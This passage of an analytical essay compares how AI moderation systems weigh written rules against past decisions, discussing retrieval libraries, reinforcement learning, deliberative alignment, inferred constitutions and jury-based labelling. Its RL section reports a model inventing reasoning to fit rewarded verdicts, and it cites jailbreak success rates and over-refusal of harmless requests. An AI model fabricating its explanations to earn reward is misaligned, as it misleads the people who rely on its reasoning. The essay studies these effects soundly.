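The past cases helped Jev in every test, but they hardly helped Laya on Reddit. Half of the Reddit comments broke no rule, so a model that always answered "no rule broken" would score 50%. On the wider test set, Jev scored below 50% with the rules alone and only slightly above it with the cases.

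Which cases a model retrieves also matters. If every retrieved case is a violation, the model may flag too many posts, as probably happened in the Bluesky test. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a Meta classifier that avoids this by always retrieving two safe and two unsafe examples. Its operators can add examples within minutes or hours, without retraining. On one unfamiliar dataset, adding 1,691 examples to the library raised the classifier's score from 0.23 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

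A library of cases can also be adapted to a new policy. *Case as Judge* tested its voting system on 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. A policy change altered the correct label for 10,000 of them. After the library's labels were updated, average precision fell only from 85% to 83%, while that of a conventionally fine-tuned model fell from 77% to 65%. But somebody had to supply the new labels, for about 8,000 of the library's 40,000 cases if the changes were spread evenly. The system never reads the policy when it decides, so the policy's wording affects decisions only through the relabelling.

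Retrieval leaves old bias in place. If clerks refused extra time to sick vendors from a group they disliked, the closest precedents for the next such vendor will be refusals. Mazzoni and Failla point out that recording where each precedent came from makes this risk visible but doesn't remove it.

### Training on carefully judged examples

An agency can avoid relying on old decisions by having experts judge a small set of cases against the policy, then training a model on their answers. The experts still use judgment, but they know which rule they are applying and have time to think.

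Such labels are slow to collect. According to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Meta's policy staff start by labelling a few hundred examples. Training other reviewers to the same standard takes about two months, after which they produce a few hundred labels a week. The paper's aim is therefore a training method that needs fewer labels.

Its answer is reinforcement learning. The model receives the policy and a case, and writes several reasoned answers. Each answer earns a reward, and training makes the better ones more likely. If *R*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, the answer's advantage is

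*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − μ) / σ.

Suppose one of four answers is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training then shifts the model towards the right answer and away from the wrong ones.

On three of Meta's moderation tasks, a few hundred examples used this way often matched or beat ordinary supervised training on tens of thousands. The paper bases its claim of a tenfold gain in data efficiency on this result. The hundredfold figure comes from another experiment on one task. The team had a model answer each of 677 examples six times and kept only the 61 on which its answers differed. Training on those 61 gave an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677.

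The filter also discarded 76 examples that the model got wrong every time, which the researchers suspect add noise. But if a model always gets a case wrong even after reading the policy, the experts may have applied an unwritten norm. An agency that uses this filter should read those cases before discarding them, because they may contain the knowledge it wanted from its experts.

When the team rewarded a model only for the right verdict, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some of its reasoning was made up to fit the verdict. The team added rewards for format, length and sound reasoning, and used a second model or human annotations to check the reasoning against a list of criteria. On one task, the full set of rewards raised a model's F1 score from 0.49 to 0.61. A model used as the checker can still approve faulty reasoning if both models misread the policy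 in the same way.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) applies the same idea to a model's own conduct, so that the model judges users' requests against OpenAI's safety policies. The training has four steps:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant policy, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A judge model that can see the policy removes poor examples.
3. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided.
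4. Reinforcement learning improves the reasoning, with the judge model helping to set the reward.

OpenAI reports that o1, the resulting model, was better than GPT-4o at refusing malicious requests and at answering harmless ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) kept the procedure but replaced the choice between complying and refusing with three types of response, one of which gives only general guidance when a topic is restricted but not forbidden. Nobody has to label the answers by hand, which saves money, but a misreading by the judge model can pass straight into training.

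Past cases may help here as well. Jin and colleagues trained two small open models to reason either about detailed rules or about brief rules with example cases, then attacked them with prompts designed to get round their safety training. One type of attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B 38% of the time after training on detailed rules and 30% after training with cases. For the other model, the figures were 80% and 79%. Models trained with cases also refused fewer harmless requests. But the rules used with cases were also shorter, so the experiment can't show whether the cases or the shorter rules made the difference.

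### Turning decisions into proposed rules

Officials' habits can also reach the model through the text, if somebody first identifies them and writes them down. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, automated the first of these steps. Constitutional AI uses a written list of principles to guide a model's judgments. The inverse method starts with judgments and looks for principles that would explain them.

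The researchers used pairs of texts in which an annotator had preferred one to the other. An agency could instead use pairs of cases that its officials treated differently. The method has five steps:

1. A language model reads each pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice.
2. Software groups principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each principle to the pairs, and the software counts how often it gives the right answer, the wrong answer or none.
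5. The software drops principles that don't help or that rarely apply, and keeps those with the largest surplus of right answers over wrong ones.

Findeis and colleagues tested whether the principles contained real information by reversing all the preferences in a set of human judgments. GPT-4o agreed with only 34% of the reversed choices without a list of principles and 61% with the inferred list. That is a large gain, but guessing would score 50%. The researchers acknowledge that such a list loses information and that other lists could fit the same data.

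For example, suppose inspectors found 200 warm fridges and let half of the owners off. "Let owners off during a delivery" predicts 160 of the decisions correctly, and so does "let owners off on the south side". The two rules are equally accurate, but a council would approve the first and reject the second. The method's main attraction is that prejudice is easier to reject when it is written as a sentence than when it is spread across a model's weights. *Decoding the Rule Book* makes a similar argument for extracting moderators' criteria, which can reveal that a model relies on something irrelevant, such as the mention of an ethnic group.

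A rule that sounds reasonable can still be biased. "Let cooperative owners off" sounds fair, but inspectors may have judged mainly people like themselves to be cooperative. The council should therefore see how each proposed rule would affect different neighbourhoods before it votes. People who know the agency also need to edit the drafts. *CHAIRO* (2026) warns that rules written by language models rely on general knowledge and often neglect a platform's own guidelines.

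The method also handles rare exceptions poorly. By default, it drops any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of the pairs, so an exception for guide dogs would probably disappear. An agency can lower that threshold, but it would then have more accidental patterns to read through. Findeis and colleagues tested whether the principles reproduce people's choices. They did not test whether anyone with authority would approve the principles, and without that approval an inferred rule only describes what officials did.

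### Asking a chosen panel

An agency that distrusts its old decisions can appoint a panel to make new ones. The panel should judge violations directly, because in an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, labels built from descriptions of the facts were harsher than direct judgments. The agency would still have to decide who should sit on the panel.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets its designer choose explicitly whose judgments count. The designer decides how many seats on a jury go to people with particular characteristics. The system learns to predict how each person who labelled the training data would judge a new item. It then repeatedly draws a jury that fits this allocation, predicts its members' verdicts and averages them. The result is the median of those averages.

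The allocation of jury seats can decide a case. Suppose a city wants to know whether a market stall blocks the pavement, and 30% of vendors but 80% of wheelchair users would say it does. A 12-seat jury split evenly between them has an expected score of 0.55, which is a violation if the cut-off is 0.5. With nine vendors and three wheelchair users, the expected score is 0.425 and the stall can stay. The result of ordinary labelling also depends on the mix of labellers, but that mix depends on who happened to take the job.

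The jurors' judgments are predictions, which will be unreliable for groups with few members in the training data. If only five wheelchair users labelled any stalls, the system has little basis for predicting what other wheelchair users would think. A panel of real people avoids this problem but costs more. Balagopalan's team collected 20 judgments per item, and at that rate 5,000 cases would need 100,000 judgments.

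A panel doesn't have a legislature's authority either. Its members may share the prejudice that the agency wanted to remove, as many restaurant customers in Washington probably did in 1950. Panelists should therefore receive the written policy and explain how their verdict follows from it, and the rule-maker should approve any departure. To keep the cost down, an agency could ask the panel only about cases where the rules and past practice conflict.

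### Reviewing the disagreements

To find those cases, the agency can run a decision-trained model and a rule-reading model side by side. In an invented example, a food-safety agency gives both models 1,000 inspection files. Its inspectors now record their reasons, so the files mention details such as deliveries. The models disagree on 100 files, which the agency gives to a panel without revealing which model reached which verdict.

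| Verdicts | Cases | What the panel finds | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules find a violation, but inspectors would let it pass | 35 | Sound leniency: the fridge was open for a delivery | Asks the council to add an exception |
| The rules find a violation, but inspectors would let it pass | 25 | Favouritism: inspectors spared owners they knew | Discards the practice and applies the rule |
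| The rules find no violation, but inspectors would fine | 12 | A sound concern: the fridge was cold, but its door seal was failing | Asks the council to add a clause |
| The rules find no violation, but inspectors would fine | 28 | Prejudice: inspectors fined newcomers for things the rules allow | Discards the practice and refunds past fines |

The agency should treat new exceptions and new bans differently. Once the council approves the exception for deliveries, the agency can apply it to pending cases, because it only spares people. The clause on door seals should apply only to later inspections, since the 12 owners could not have known about it.

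The wording of the exception also needs testing. "No fine if the owner has a reasonable explanation" might cover all 35 sound cases but also 20 of the 25 cases of favouritism, because inspectors accepted their friends' excuses. "No fine if the reading was taken within 15 minutes of a delivery" might cover 33 of the sound cases and only 2 of the cases of favouritism. The narrower wording would miss two deserving owners but give inspectors much less room to favour their friends.

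Some disagreements will come from the way the agency prompts the rule-reading model. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, tried 11 ways of asking language models whether to approve or remove a comment. Some replies indicated both actions or gave no clear answer. The prompt also affected how well the verdicts matched the moderators' final decisions. An agency should therefore run each file through the model several times before it sends a disagreement to the panel.

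This method's main weakness is that nobody checks the 900 files on which the models agree. Two models working from Florida's speeding tickets, for example, would agree and both miss the discounts that officers hid by writing down lower speeds. If both models are wrong on 3% of the 900 files, there are 27 errors, and a random sample of 100 files would contain about three. Such a sample is worth reading, but even a careful panel can't spot a false entry without evidence from outside the file.

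### Sending unclear cases to people

Most systems let software decide the easy cases and send the rest to a person, as Google Ads does with unclear images. Luo and colleagues report that the Google Ads system also copies violation labels to similar-looking images, so a single mistake can affect many adverts.

This arrangement works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. Mazzoni and Failla tested this by keeping only the verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.8. On Bluesky posts, Jev was right 86.7% of the time overall. Its confidence reached 0.8 on 71.9% of the posts, and it was right about 94.3% of those.

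At these rates, full automation would make about 133 mistakes in 1,000 posts. If people reviewed the posts on which Jev was less confident, Jev would decide 719 and get 41 wrong. People would decide the other 281, of which Jev would have gotten 92, or about a third, wrong. Laya's confidence was much less useful. On the six large subreddits, Laya was confident about only 2% of comments, and half of those verdicts were wrong.

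When a model reasons before it answers, its reasoning has usually settled the verdict by the time it gives one, so the probability it reports is close to 0 or 1 even in hard cases. Meta's researchers got more useful scores by averaging over several reasoned answers. They also had the model give a first verdict, check specific facts and then give a final verdict. On one task, this raised the share of violations the model could catch at 90% precision from 5% to 59%.

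Besides low confidence, a lack of similar past cases can be a reason to involve a person. The Xiaohongshu system refers a post to human review when it finds no past case similar enough, which helps with new kinds of content that a model might misjudge with high confidence.

Neither test detects consistent prejudice. A model trained on the decisions of the vendors' clerks would be as confident in refusing immigrants extra time as in granting it to the majority, so neither result would look unclear. The agency would also need to have people review a random sample of confident verdicts and the cases in which the model's verdict conflicts with the written rule.

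### Which source wins

The most serious objection to all these methods is that they can hide the choice of whether rules or past decisions prevail when the two conflict. An agency may say it considers both, but if nobody has decided which prevails, the outcome depends on details of the software.

Meta's retrieval classifier shows how arbitrary the result can be. Chen and colleagues reversed every label in its library, so that safe examples were marked unsafe and vice versa. If the classifier had simply followed its precedents, nearly all its verdicts would have reversed too. Of the safe items, 99.5% changed to unsafe, but only 12.3% of the unsafe items changed to safe. The researchers attribute the difference to the safety training of the underlying language model. The classifier therefore followed precedents that counted against someone far more often than those in someone's favour, although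 nobody had adopted that as a policy.

A designer can avoid this by stating a precedence rule in advance. The table shows how many verdicts the panel would reject under each of four simple precedence rules, applied to the 100 disputed restaurant files. The 12 fines for door seals count as wrong because the owners had no notice.

| Precedence rule | Fines | Verdicts the panel would reject |
|---|---|---|
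| The written rule wins | 60 | 35 |
| Past practice wins | 40 | 65 |
| Fine only if both sources would | 0 | 25 |
| Fine if either source would | 100 | 75 |

Fining only when both sources agree does best here, but that result depends on the invented numbers. This approach wrongly lets people off in the 25 cases of favouritism, while the written rule wrongly fines people in the 35 cases of sound leniency. It therefore does better than the written rule only when officials' leniency is more often sound than corrupt.

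The count also leaves out who is harmed, and leniency towards someone who breaks a rule can harm the people the rule protects. Requiring agreement would protect residents who break a forgotten bylaw by hanging laundry on their balconies. But it would also have let Washington's restaurants go on refusing Black customers, because officials had stopped enforcing the law that prohibited this.

A designer could also have the model follow past decisions only where the written rule is unclear. This respects the rule-maker's authority and uses officials' experience where it is most valuable. But someone has to decide when a rule is unclear, and a model that found every clause unclear would in effect put past decisions ahead of the rules. An agency could reduce that risk by listing the vague terms, such as "promptly" or "reasonable", for which the model may consult past decisions.

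Precedents can also bind in a more limited way. On X's Community Notes, users propose notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, proposes publishing a note if the ratings support it more strongly, on several measures, than they supported a note that X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule would have published 75.4% of the notes that the existing system published, plus 35,945 others. Independent raters judged these additional notes about as good as the notes that only the existing system published.

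Applied to restaurants, this method would require a fine for a fridge at 9°C with no delivery if an inspector had fined the owner of one at 7°C with no delivery. It would not determine the outcome for a fridge at 9°C during a delivery, because the higher temperature makes that case worse but the delivery makes it less serious. The method avoids vague comparisons of similarity, but one unfair fine at 6°C would count against the owner of every warmer fridge. And if another inspector had given only a warning at 8°C, the two precedents would conflict at 7°C, and the AI would have to follow the written rule or ask a person to decide.

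The agency could instead apply the written rule unless the rule-maker has approved an exception. Past decisions would influence how the rule is written but never override it in a particular case. This is slower, because an owner with a good reason the rule doesn't cover must wait for an amendment or rely on a reviewer who can make an exception. But owners can find out in advance which standard applies, and know whom to ask to change it.

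The agency should publish whichever method it adopts and check that the system follows it. One easy test is to reverse the labels in the case library, as Chen and colleagues did. If the written rule is supposed to take precedence over past decisions, the verdicts in clear cases should stay the same.
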